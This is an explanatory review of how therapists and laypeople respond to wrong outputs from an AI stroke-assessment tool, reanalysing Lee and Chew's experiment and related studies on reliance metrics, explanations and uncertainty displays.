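# How laypeople and domain experts respond when AI decision support is wrong, with stroke rehabilitation as the main case

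## What counts as overreliance, and who counts as an expert?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Developers have built it for breast cancer screening, loan decisions and stroke rehabilitation, where it analyses a patient's arm movement and proposes a score. These tools make mistakes, and a wrong prediction may lead a therapist to doubt her own judgment and give the wrong score for a movement she would otherwise have scored correctly.

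Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, under-reliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. There is some evidence that professionals overrely less than laypeople do. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew found that wrong outputs damaged laypeople's assessments of stroke patients more than therapists'. How much such a finding means depends on what the researchers counted as overreliance and whom they counted as an expert, and studies differ on both.

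Overreliance is an outcome, and one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, give the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. But a doctor who checks carefully, finds the case ambiguous and sides with the software can produce the same data. Warren and colleagues also mention simple error and the wish to escape responsibility as causes of overreliance. A count of accepted wrong outputs is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless the researchers also observed how people reached their decisions.

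### How therapists judge an arm movement

Stroke often leaves one arm weak or hard to control, and therapists follow recovery partly by watching the patient make everyday movements, such as lifting a cup to the mouth. Lee and Chew used this movement and asked for two judgments about it. Range of motion is how closely the patient reaches the target position, here the wrist at the mouth. Compensation is the use of other joints or the trunk to complete a movement the affected limb cannot make normally, for instance by leaning sideways or backward. A patient may reach the target only by moving the trunk, and an observer who watches only the hand will judge the movement successful.

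Standard scales make these judgments comparable between clinics. The Fugl-Meyer Assessment measures impairment. In its upper-limb motor part, the therapist scores 33 items from 0 (the patient cannot do it) to 2 (the patient does it fully), for a maximum of 66. The Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) is closer to daily life. It has 19 tasks of grasping, gripping, pinching and moving the whole arm, and the therapist scores each from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 57. A patient who finishes a task but takes abnormally long gets a 2.

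Competent therapists sometimes disagree about such scores, so an AI output in an experiment is "wrong" if it differs from the study's reference answer. In Lee and Chew's data, one therapist set the reference answers after watching the videos without any AI output. A participant who disagrees with that therapist counts as wrong, even where other therapists would agree with the participant.

### The usual experiment

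Most experiments borrow their design from research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The participant scores a case alone, sees the AI output, and then keeps or changes the score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a stepwise procedure of this kind. Since the output is right or wrong and the participant finally accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

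| AI output | Final decision | Outcome | What the first answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Appropriate reliance | Whether the AI corrected an error or merely confirmed a right answer |
| Right | Reject | Under-reliance | Whether the person held on to an error or dropped a right answer |
| Wrong | Accept | Overreliance | Whether the person gave up a right answer or had already made the same error |
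| Wrong | Reject | Appropriate reliance | Whether the person kept a right answer or found it only at the second attempt |

Researchers disagree about whether people are overreliant when they accept a wrong output after making the same mistake on their own. Ten of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments counted these people as overreliant, which the two call the traditional view. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave them out, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The choice matters a good deal when comparing experts with laypeople, because laypeople start out wrong more often and so can be counted as overreliant many times on the traditional view without ever changing an answer.

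But asking for a first answer may itself reduce overreliance. Lee and Chew point to earlier work in which people overrelied less when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. So the usual experiment may understate overreliance in a clinic where the score appears on the screen together with the video. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing reviewers who worked with AI recommendations with others who worked without them. It counted overreliance where assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. This design is more natural, but it doesn't record whether any individual changed their mind.

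### Why agreement, trust and accuracy are poor substitutes

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI, but people with the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in six of nine cases, each with two possible answers, and a person follows it in six. If those are the six it got right, all nine of the person's answers are correct. If the person instead rejects three right outputs, only three answers are correct. The same arithmetic underlies an example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), where AI accuracy and agreement are both 66.7% and final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

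Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system, but trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and the two are only loosely linked. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between self-reported reliance and how often people followed the AI's recommendations, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. That figure covers following the AI whether it was right or wrong, not overreliance specifically. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists unreliability, bias and misread rating items as reasons to observe behaviour instead of using questionnaires. Trust ratings can also poorly reflect a system's accuracy. Lee and Chew's participants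 gave one version of the tool a trust score of about 74 out of 100 when it had been right in three cases out of eight.

Confidence is no better as a guide. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the answer, and was 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence barely changed after people saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation, even though accuracy did not.

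Overall accuracy is what patients ultimately care about, but it is a poor measure of overreliance because it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the advice were correct in 61.8% of trials, compared with 66.9% for people who also saw explanations and separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. But the second group followed wrong advice in 16.1% of all trials, compared with 14.1% for the first. That difference may be due to chance, since the experiment's four groups did not differ significantly on the trials where the AI was wrong. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people had become better at catching errors.

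They had mostly become more willing to agree with the AI, which improves accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. Between the same two groups, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If people had behaved the same way with a tool that was right in only three cases out of eight, their accuracy would have dropped by more than one and a half percentage points.

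### Taking a fall in accuracy apart

A better approach is to look only at the cases where the AI is wrong and to ask what happened to the answers people started with. Let *a* be the share of these cases that a person gets right alone. Let *s* be the share of those right answers that the person abandons after seeing the AI output, and *r* the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects. Accuracy afterwards consists of the right answers kept plus the wrong answers corrected:

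accuracy after = a·(1 − s) + (1 − a)·r

Subtracting this from *a* gives the performance degradation, the fall in accuracy from before to after:

degradation = a·s − (1 − a)·r

A hypothetical expert with *a* = 0.85, *s* = 0.10 and *r* = 0 loses 0.85 × 0.10, or 8.5 percentage points. A hypothetical layperson with *a* = 0.65, *s* = 0.28 and *r* = 0 loses 18.2 points. Here the larger fall does reflect weaker resistance, because the layperson gives up right answers almost three times as often.

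A smaller fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a person is less easily swayed, because someone with a lower starting accuracy has fewer right answers to lose. If a layperson who starts at 65% accuracy abandoned right answers at the expert's rate of 10%, the fall would be only 6.5 points, and the layperson would seem harder to sway than the expert. Equal falls can also hide different rates of switching. Someone who starts at 90% and abandons 10% of their right answers loses 9 points, as does someone who starts at 45% and abandons 20%. If a study reports only the size of each group's fall, readers can't tell which group is more easily swayed. They also need each group's starting accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong, and preferably the number of right answers abandoned.

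The correction term *r* is easy to forget because it is often close to zero. When there are only two possible answers, a person who is initially wrong on a case the AI also gets wrong has given the same answer as the AI, and can correct it only by rejecting the answer they both gave. Stroke assessment uses three-step scores, so a wrong output can also move someone to the right score. Suppose the reference score is 1, a therapist first says 0 and the tool gives 2. If the therapist compromises on 1, the final score is correct. Such corrections reduce the measured fall without changing *s*. In the layperson's case above, correcting a fifth of the initial errors would reduce the fall from 18.2 points to 11.2.

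Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these things. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is calculated over cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person's final answer is still right. It equals 1 − *s* in the notation above. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is calculated over cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Both run from 0 to 1. A person who accepts every output scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who ignores the AI scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR, so neither measure is very informative alone.

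Their own experiment shows that accuracy alone can hide mistakes in how people rely on AI. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI outputs that were right for half of them. In the group that saw only the AI's output, accuracy changed little, from 55.5% to 53.9%. But RSR was about 72%, meaning that people abandoned about 28% of their initially right answers when the AI was wrong, and RAIR was about 30%, meaning that they corrected only about 30% of their initial errors when the AI was right. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Its RAIR was higher, at 39%, and its RSR was not significantly different. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations but lowered RSR compared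 with no explanation.

Some rates of this kind still depend on which cases come up. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The AI misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases they had right at first, but the rate was above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

Many studies, including Lee and Chew's, report an F1-score instead of accuracy. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose 16 of 40 videos show compensation, and a participant flags ten videos, eight of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and the F1-score is about 62, although the participant has judged 75% of the videos correctly. The formula for degradation is exact for accuracy but only a guide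 for F1-scores, where a fall of 10 points does not mean that ten more answers in every hundred were wrong.

None of these figures shows whether a person acted unreasonably. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate two challenges, forming correct beliefs about how likely the AI is to be right and making the best decision with the information available. If a tool is right nine times in ten and its user six times in ten, it may be sensible for the user to follow the tool even though it is occasionally wrong. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between random errors, which have no detectable pattern, and systematic ones. Expertise should help only with errors that can be detected, such as a full score for a patient who is plainly leaning back in the chair.

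### Three comparisons under the word "expert"

A domain expert has training and experience in the task the decision is about, but need not know anything about AI. Studies differ in whom they compare experts with, so those presented as tests of the effect of expertise may be testing quite different things.

Comparing professionals with laypeople, who have no professional training in the task, tests the combined effect of schooling, practice and professional responsibility. Comparing novices (students and junior clinicians) with experienced clinicians mainly tests the effect of practice, because both groups have learned what compensation is and differ mainly in how many patients they have seen. Even if both groups were equally easy to mislead, laypeople could still be easier to mislead because they lack the training that both groups share.

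Specialists differ from clinicians in other specialties in how well their experience matches the task. An emergency physician may have practised for twenty years and be used to deciding quickly, yet still read chest X-rays less well than a radiologist with five years of practice. In this case the more senior clinician is less skilled at the task, whereas a consultant is usually both more senior and more skilled than a student.

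The labels in the literature don't reliably show which groups a study compared. Raees and Papangelis count lay users and crowd workers as "novices", and 20 of their 22 experiments studied that group, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Mishra and colleagues required some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so their participants were neither experts nor quite laypeople. Lee and Chew's laypeople were university students with no experience in stroke rehabilitation, so they were not novice clinicians. The therapists in the same experiment had worked in the field for almost 13 years on average, and a newly qualified therapist could fall anywhere between the two groups.

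## What happened when therapists and laypeople used the same faulty stroke assessment tool?

Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten university students to score videos of the cup-to-mouth movement, first alone and then after seeing a neural network's score and an explanation for it. The network was wrong in five of every eight cases. In those cases, the students' performance fell by 18.0 F1 points with one kind of explanation and 14.0 with another, while the therapists' fell by 8.6 and 2.8.

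Laypeople's performance fell at least twice as much as therapists' with either type of explanation, but only 17 people took part, and the drops reflect very few decisions. Lee and Chew also concluded that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21%, but that figure measures something else.

### How the videos got their reference scores

The videos come from an older dataset described in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020). The researchers recorded 15 stroke patients, 13 men and two women, with a Kinect sensor, a camera that tracks the positions of the body's joints. Each patient made the movement ten times with the arm affected by the stroke and ten times with the other arm, for a total of 300 videos. The patients ranged from mildly to severely impaired, and their Fugl-Meyer scores averaged 37 out of 66.

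The therapist who set the reference answers had also helped recruit these patients and measured their impairment. That therapist may have known things about them that participants could not see on video.

Range of motion and compensation are each scored from 0 to 2, but the scoring guide has gaps. For range of motion, a patient gets 1 if the hand travels less than halfway to the target and 2 if it reaches the target, so there is no score for a hand that stops three-quarters of the way. For compensation, a patient gets 1 if one joint compensates noticeably and 0 if more than two do, so there is no score for a patient who compensates with exactly two. Careful therapists could easily give the same patient different scores in these cases.

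There is some evidence that therapists disagree on these scores. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Personalized Interaction of a Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation Therapy*, compared two therapists' scores on this dataset. On the cup exercise, the two agreed with an F1-score of about 75, while the paper's neural network agreed with the therapists' scores at about 83. (These figures cover the exercise as a whole, not range of motion and compensation separately.) A network trained on one person's scores can pick up that person's habits, so close agreement with the reference scores doesn't guarantee that its outputs are right. Another experienced therapist might have given some of the scores that Lee and Chew counted as wrong.

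### What the tool showed its users

Lee and Chew trained a new network on this dataset, using measurements from the tracked joints as inputs rather than the video images themselves. The measurements for range of motion included elbow and shoulder angles and the distance from wrist to head, while those for compensation included the displacement of the head, spine and shoulder. To test the network, they trained it on all the patients but one, had it score the patient they had left out, and repeated this for every patient. The average F1-score was about 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. They also used this test to choose the network's settings, so the scores would probably be slightly lower for new patients.

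Participants used two versions of the tool. The salient-feature version showed the predicted score and the three measurements that had most influenced it. Lee and Chew identified these measurements with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. A radar chart compared the measurements on the patient's affected and unaffected sides, because therapists already judge the affected side against the unaffected one. Therapists could be expected to like this version, because in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, seven other therapists rated a tool with this sort of analysis 5.73 out of 7 for usefulness, and a tool that gave only predicted scores 4.55.

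The counterfactual version showed the same score and chart, plus a few lines of text about how the measurements would have to change for the network to give a different score. In one example, the network gave a patient 2 for range of motion. According to the text, the score would drop to 0 if the maximum shoulder abduction (how far the arm lifts away from the side) fell to 0.65 and the range of elbow flexion fell to 0.19. Lee and Chew expected that salient features would mostly help people confirm the tool's prediction, and that counterfactuals would make them question it.

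The counterfactual version also contained the salient features, so the experiment compared a chart with the same chart plus extra text. Any difference could come from the counterfactual content, or from having more to read and spending longer on the case. Nobody saw the predicted score without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none.

### Who took part and what they did

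The therapists had five to 25 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation. Five were occupational therapists, who help patients with daily activities, and two were physiotherapists. Of the laypeople, eight were undergraduates and two were graduate students. Every participant, including the laypeople, first went through a tutorial on how to score the movements.

Each participant used both versions, in random order, and made eight decisions with each. Lee and Chew picked the cases so that five outputs in each set were wrong and three were right. With each version, the therapists together saw 35 wrong outputs and 21 right ones, and the laypeople saw 50 wrong and 30 right.

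In both versions, Lee and Chew kept the AI output behind a separate tab until participants had given their first answer. They intended this as a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before accepting a recommendation. So even the version that misled people more had some protection against overreliance.

### How many right answers did the wrong outputs cost?

When the tool's output was right, therapists improved after seeing it with counterfactuals, and laypeople improved after seeing it with salient features. The therapists' gain was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Over all eight cases, performance mostly fell, as expected with a tool that is usually wrong.

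| Group and version | Fall in performance after wrong outputs (F1 points) | Same fall as a number of decisions | Change in agreement within the group after wrong outputs (F1 points) | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists, salient features | 8.6 | 3 of 35 | +1.4 | 49 seconds |
| Therapists, counterfactuals | 2.8 | 1 of 35 | −7.9 | 70 seconds |
| Laypeople, salient features | 18.0 | 9 of 50 | +8.0 | 63 seconds |
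| Laypeople, counterfactuals | 14.0 | 7 of 50 | −15.3 | 80 seconds |

Lee and Chew do not give the numbers of decisions, so those here are reconstructed from the percentages. They call the falls F1-scores, but they also describe performance as the percentage of correct decisions, and all four falls correspond to whole numbers of decisions. Nine of 50 is exactly 18%, seven of 50 is exactly 14%, three of 35 is 8.6%, and one of 35 is 2.9%, which is within rounding of the published 2.8%. The figures are therefore probably accuracies. The F1 label can still be correct, because one common way of averaging F1-scores across categories gives exactly the accuracy.

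On this reading, after seeing wrong outputs, the seven therapists together had three fewer right answers when the outputs came with salient features and one fewer when they came with counterfactuals. The ten laypeople together had nine fewer with salient features and seven fewer with counterfactuals. These losses are net of any errors that people corrected.

Having fewer right answers to lose probably doesn't explain why the therapists' accuracy fell less. If neither group corrected any errors and both abandoned the same share of their right answers, the therapists' starting accuracy on these cases must have been only 48% of the laypeople's with salient features (8.6 divided by 18.0) and 20% with counterfactuals. It would be very strange for people with 13 years of experience to start so far behind students who had just done a tutorial. Only the reference itself could push the therapists'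 starting accuracy down, if the cases the network got "wrong" were often ones where therapists disagree with each other. That could account for part of the gap, but hardly for a factor of two.

With salient features, wrong outputs also made participants' scores more alike, especially among laypeople, because participants were converging on the same mistake. A clinic that judged its tool by whether staff agreed more often would have seen this as an improvement.

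### What the 21% counts

Lee and Chew state that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with salient features. Participants made 136 final decisions with each type of explanation (17 people with eight cases each), and 29 more counted as right with counterfactuals, which is 21% of 136. These decisions include cases where the AI was right, so the figure doesn't measure overreliance.

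The figure is also a net one. With counterfactuals, therapists accepted 11 fewer wrong outputs but rejected six more correct ones, for a net gain of five. Laypeople accepted 28 fewer wrong outputs and rejected four more correct ones, for a net gain of 24. The two gains add up to 29, so the published counts are at least consistent with one another.

Of the 85 wrong outputs shown with each version, participants accepted 39 fewer with counterfactuals, a drop of 46 percentage points. But they also rejected ten more of the 51 right outputs, a rise of 20 points. The 21% figure therefore understates the fall in overreliance and omits the rise in under-reliance. Counterfactuals seem to have made people more reluctant to follow the tool in general, which helped overall because the tool was wrong five times out of eight.

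Both groups accepted fewer wrong outputs but rejected more right ones, and the tradeoff was much better for laypeople. Therapists' acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 31 percentage points (11 in 35), while their rejection of right outputs rose by almost as much, 29 points (six in 21). Laypeople's acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 56 points (28 in 50), while their rejection of right outputs rose by 13 points (four in 30).

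### How accurate would the tool have to be before counterfactuals did harm?

Lee and Chew did not ask this, but their counts allow a rough answer. Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are right. Let *w* be the drop in acceptance per wrong output, and *c* the rise in rejection per right output. For each decision, counterfactuals save (1 − *p*)·*w* right answers and cost *p*·*c*. The two are equal when

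*p* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *c*)

The break-even accuracy is 0.314 ÷ (0.314 + 0.286), or about 52%, for therapists and 0.560 ÷ (0.560 + 0.133), or about 81%, for laypeople. If the tool is more accurate than a group's break-even point, counterfactuals reduce the number of right decisions that group makes overall.

| Share of AI outputs that are right | Therapists: change in right decisions per 100 | Laypeople: change in right decisions per 100 |
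|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (as in the experiment) | +9 | +30 |
| 60% | −5 | +14 |
| 80% | −17 | about 0 |
| 90% | −23 | −6 |

The network's cross-validated F1-scores were 79 for compensation and 93 for range of motion. If we treat these as approximate accuracies, a therapist using the tool at its normal level of performance would do worse with counterfactuals than with salient features alone on both judgments. A layperson would do about as well with either on compensation, and slightly worse with counterfactuals on range of motion.

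These estimates assume that the rates measured with a mostly wrong tool would also hold for a mostly right one, and they may well not. People who use a reliable tool for a while may learn to trust it and reject fewer of its right outputs. The counts are also tiny. Therapists rejected six more right outputs with counterfactuals. If they had rejected three more, their break-even point would be 69%, and if they had rejected nine more, it would be 42%. The same change of three decisions in either direction would put the laypeople's break-even point at 71% or 94%.

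A more serious difficulty is that the counts don't fit the falls in performance. If the reconstruction above is right, laypeople gave up nine right answers after seeing wrong outputs with salient features and seven with counterfactuals, a difference of only two. Yet they accepted 28 fewer wrong outputs with counterfactuals. Therapists gave up three right answers with salient features and one with counterfactuals, also a difference of two, but accepted 11 fewer wrong outputs. People holding on to their first answers better can explain only four of the 39 fewer acceptances.

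One possible explanation is that participants' first answers, before they saw any AI output, were already much better in the counterfactual version. Laypeople would have needed 26 more right first answers out of 50, and therapists nine more out of 35. A gap this large would be surprising, because Lee and Chew counterbalanced the sets of cases, which should have evened out differences in difficulty. Another possibility is that they counted every rejection of a wrong output as a right decision, even when the participant's own score was also wrong, which can easily happen on a three-step scale. The drop in agreement among laypeople fits this explanation, since people who reject the same wrong score may choose different alternatives.

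If the first explanation is correct, the counterfactuals did not cause most of the difference, and if the second is, they may have reduced overreliance substantially while hardly improving anyone's scores. Either way, they probably did not produce 29 more right decisions, and the break-even points are better read as an illustration of the trade-off than as thresholds a clinic could use.

### Trust and time

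Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how far they could trust each version's scores or analysis. They gave the counterfactual version about 45 and the salient-feature version 74, although both had been right in 37.5% of cases. One therapist thought the salient-feature version "is more accurate". Lee and Chew take the counterfactual version's lower rating as a sign that counterfactuals may help people estimate a tool's accuracy.

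That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The question was about trust, and a rating of 45 does not mean that someone believed the tool was right 45% of the time. The low rating may just reflect that participants found the counterfactual version less useful, more frustrating and more effortful. One therapist said that reading counterfactuals as text "could be more confusing". The rating was closer to the tool's actual accuracy only because that accuracy was so low. If the tool had been right in 80% of cases, a rating of 74 would have been close and 45 would have been far too low. To show that an explanation helps people judge accuracy, researchers would need to vary the tool's accuracy and see whether trust changes with it.

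Counterfactuals also added 21 seconds (43%) per decision for therapists and 17 seconds (27%) for laypeople. Therapists were faster than laypeople with both versions, so their smaller losses did not come from spending longer on each case.

When asked to choose, the participants split evenly, with eight preferring each version and one neutral. Those who preferred salient features found the chart quicker to read. Those who preferred counterfactuals valued them as "a second view" or as a way to settle doubts. (The published breakdown lists eight therapists and nine laypeople, so one person seems to be in the wrong row.)

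### Could the gap between therapists and laypeople be chance?

Lee and Chew tested for significant changes among therapists and among laypeople separately. They note that overreliance "has shown more significance with laypersons" than with therapists, but they report no test of whether laypeople's performance fell by more than therapists' did.

This is a well-known mistake. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example in which two groups have the same average effect, but one group's results are more spread out. When each group is tested separately, only the group with less spread shows a significant effect. The comparison here is even less fair because there were ten laypeople and seven therapists, so an effect of the same size is more likely to reach significance among the laypeople.

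The reconstructed numbers allow a crude version of the missing test. Therapists lost three answers out of 35 and laypeople lost nine out of 50, which gives a p-value of 0.34 (Fisher's exact test). If the two groups were equally easy to mislead, a gap at least this large would still turn up about a third of the time. For the counterfactual version, therapists lost one out of 35 and laypeople lost seven out of 50, which gives a p-value of 0.13. Combining both versions gives a p-value of about 0.05.

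Even these figures make the result look stronger than it is, because they treat every decision as independent. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that a study comparing groups should use the number of people as its sample size, since repeated answers from one person tend to be similar. In their example, researchers take two measurements from each of ten people and analyze them as if they came from 20 people, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44. In Lee and Chew's experiment, the nine answers that laypeople lost with salient features could be spread almost one per person, or they could come almost entirely from two people who followed nearly all of the tool's suggestions. The group averages would be the same in both cases, but only the first would tell us much about laypeople in general.

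Small studies can detect only large effects, so the effects they report also tend to be too large. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated measurements and looked at the correlations that came out significant by chance. These were between about 0.5 and 0.75 with 15 observations, and between about 0.2 and 0.25 with 100. The factor of two between laypeople and therapists is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow in a bigger study. The factor of five with counterfactuals compares seven lost answers with one, and one more mistake by a therapist would have halved it.

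Another weakness is that nobody scored the videos twice without seeing an AI output in between. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, and Makin and Orban de Xivry advise treating before-and-after changes as tentative if there is no control group. This probably matters less here because a second look alone should shift performance in the same direction whether the AI output is right or wrong, but performance rose after right outputs and fell after wrong ones.

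### What else differed between the two groups?

Even if the gap is real, it might not be due to expertise in rehabilitation. The therapists were between 25 and 54 years old, while eight of the ten laypeople were between 18 and 24. The laypeople also rated their experience with technology such as voice assistants and activity trackers higher, at 5.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.94 for the therapists. That experience might have made them more willing to believe a computer's score. It might also have helped them read the radar chart, in which case laypeople with less technical experience, such as many patients and family carers, could do worse than the students did. There were too few participants to separate the effects of age and technical experience from the effect of thirteen years of watching patients move.

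The laypeople also had no professional stake in their scores and would never have to explain a wrong one to a patient or colleague. Nothing was at stake for the therapists in the experiment either, but they may still have been cautious out of habit.

The tool was wrong in 62.5% of cases, much more often than the network was in its own tests, and a user who noticed this would have good reason to ignore it. If participants did notice, the experiment understates how often people would accept a wrong output from a tool that is usually right. The trust rating of 74 suggests that many did not notice, at least with salient features. Therapists in a clinic would see wrong outputs far less often but might be less prepared for each one, and these results can't show whether they would accept more or fewer wrong outputs overall.

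Lee and Chew acknowledge some of this. They say that their sample was small, that they studied a single clinical task, and that other kinds of model and other ways of displaying explanations might give different results. They also note that small samples are common in this kind of research. Experienced therapists are hard to recruit, and each session takes time.

The result still suggests that therapists resist wrong AI output better than laypeople do. Laypeople lost more right answers than therapists with both versions of the tool, and therapists would have needed an implausibly poor start for this to be because they had fewer right answers to lose. The difference is also what one would expect, since therapists know what a compensating shoulder looks like. But the experiment can't provide a useful estimate of how much better therapists resist, and it doesn't show that they are safe from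 being misled. They lost only three answers in 35, but they were specialists who had committed to a score before seeing the AI output.

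## What have later stroke rehabilitation studies found about therapists and wrong outputs?

Later studies confirm that wrong outputs can mislead therapists. None of them included laypeople, so they couldn't test whether the gap between therapists and laypeople replicates. The closest comparison was between therapists and a mixed group of students and other health workers, and the two groups accepted wrong outputs about equally often.

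The studies come from the research group behind the 2023 experiment and use the same recordings of 15 stroke patients. This makes their results easier to compare, but any flaw in the reference scores affects all of them.

### Looking at similar patients first

In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether therapists who are first getting to know a tool (the "onboarding" stage) rely on it more sensibly if they can see how it did on similar patients. The sixteen therapists who took part had between three months and 30 years of experience. The median was five years, so most had worked for less time than the seven therapists in the 2023 study.

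Each therapist used two versions of the tool. One showed the predicted score and a radar chart of the three most influential measurements, like the salient-feature version of 2023. The other added a map of past recordings, with similar movements close together. Therapists could click on a new patient's nearest neighbours to see pictures of them, and could read how impaired each neighbour was, how accurate the network had been on that person, and how far therapists had agreed on the score. With each version, therapists scored eight videos without AI help and then again after seeing the AI output, which was wrong for four of them.

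| | Chart only | Chart and similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| F1-score when the output was wrong, alone → with AI | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| F1-score when the output was right, alone → with AI | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| F1-score over all cases, alone → with AI | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |
| Average time per decision | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |

After wrong outputs, therapists' performance fell by 11 points with the chart only and by 7 points with the map of similar patients. Lee and colleagues conclude that the map reduced overreliance. But on these cases therapists were already 7 points better with the map version before they saw any AI output, although the researchers had counterbalanced the cases. Most of the 11-point difference between the two versions' final scores was therefore there from the start. The researchers also tested each fall separately and did not test whether the two falls differed.

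The fall of 11 points is close to the 8.6 points that therapists lost with nearly the same display in 2023, and well below the 18.0 that laypeople lost. This is only weak evidence that therapists lose less than laypeople, because the tool was wrong in half the cases this time instead of five in eight, and the laypeople's figure comes from the same ten students.

### A difference of one decision

The same paper also reports that therapists made the right decision 88.9% of the time with the chart only and 89.6% with similar patients, a difference of 0.7 percentage points (the paper's discussion section gives 2.7). These shares are hard to reconcile with the F1-scores of 68 and 79, because they imply that therapists decided correctly on about 89% of the wrong outputs.

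The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted every rejection of a wrong output as a right decision, even when the therapist's own score was also wrong. This would explain why the two sets of figures differ only when the output is wrong. When the output is right, accepting it is the same as giving the right score, and the figures nearly match (88.9% and 88). The decision counts in the 2023 experiment had the same problem, so this explanation now looks more likely there too.

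The published percentages all fit whole numbers of decisions if therapists made 144 decisions with each version, half of them on wrong outputs. (Sixteen therapists with eight cases each would make only 128, so the data may include two more people.) On this reconstruction, therapists using the chart alone had 57 of 72 answers right before they saw the wrong outputs and 49 afterwards. They accepted eight wrong outputs and rejected 64, but in 15 of those 64 cases their own score was also wrong. With the version that showed similar patients, they went from 62 right answers to 57, accepted seven wrong outputs, and gave a wrong score of their own in eight other cases.

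Therapists accepted one fewer wrong output with the map. After accounting for the wrong answers they corrected, they ended up with 14% fewer right answers with the chart alone (eight of 57) and 8% fewer with the map (five of 62), a difference of three decisions. The map may have helped, but this experiment is too small to tell.

### Showing uncertainty as distance

Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, tried to warn users about doubtful outputs. One version of their tool showed the network's confidence as a number, the highest probability it assigned to any possible score. The other used the distance between the patient's movement and typical movements for the score the network gave, on the idea that an output deserves less confidence when the two are unlike.

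The calculation starts from the network's internal representation of each movement, which is a long list of numbers and so can be treated as a point in space. For each of the three scores (0, 1 and 2), Lee and Tok take the average position of the recordings with that score, called the centroid. They measure the distance *d* from the new movement to each centroid, divide it by the largest distance *D*, and subtract the result from 1:

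nearness = 1 − *d* ÷ *D*

They then turn the three values into shares that add up to 100%:

confidence in a score = e^(nearness to that score) ÷ sum of e^(nearness) over all three scores

Suppose *D* is 10 and the new movement lies at distances 2, 6 and 8 from the three centroids. The nearness values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the confidences are about 45%, 30% and 25%. A movement equally far from all three centroids gets 33% for each.

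These percentages are easy to misread. Nearness runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible percentage is 58%, for a movement exactly on one centroid and as far as possible from the other two. A therapist who read 45% as the chance that the output was right would distrust an output that is fairly secure by this measure. Users of this version also saw the map with the centroids and nearest neighbours, which may have helped.

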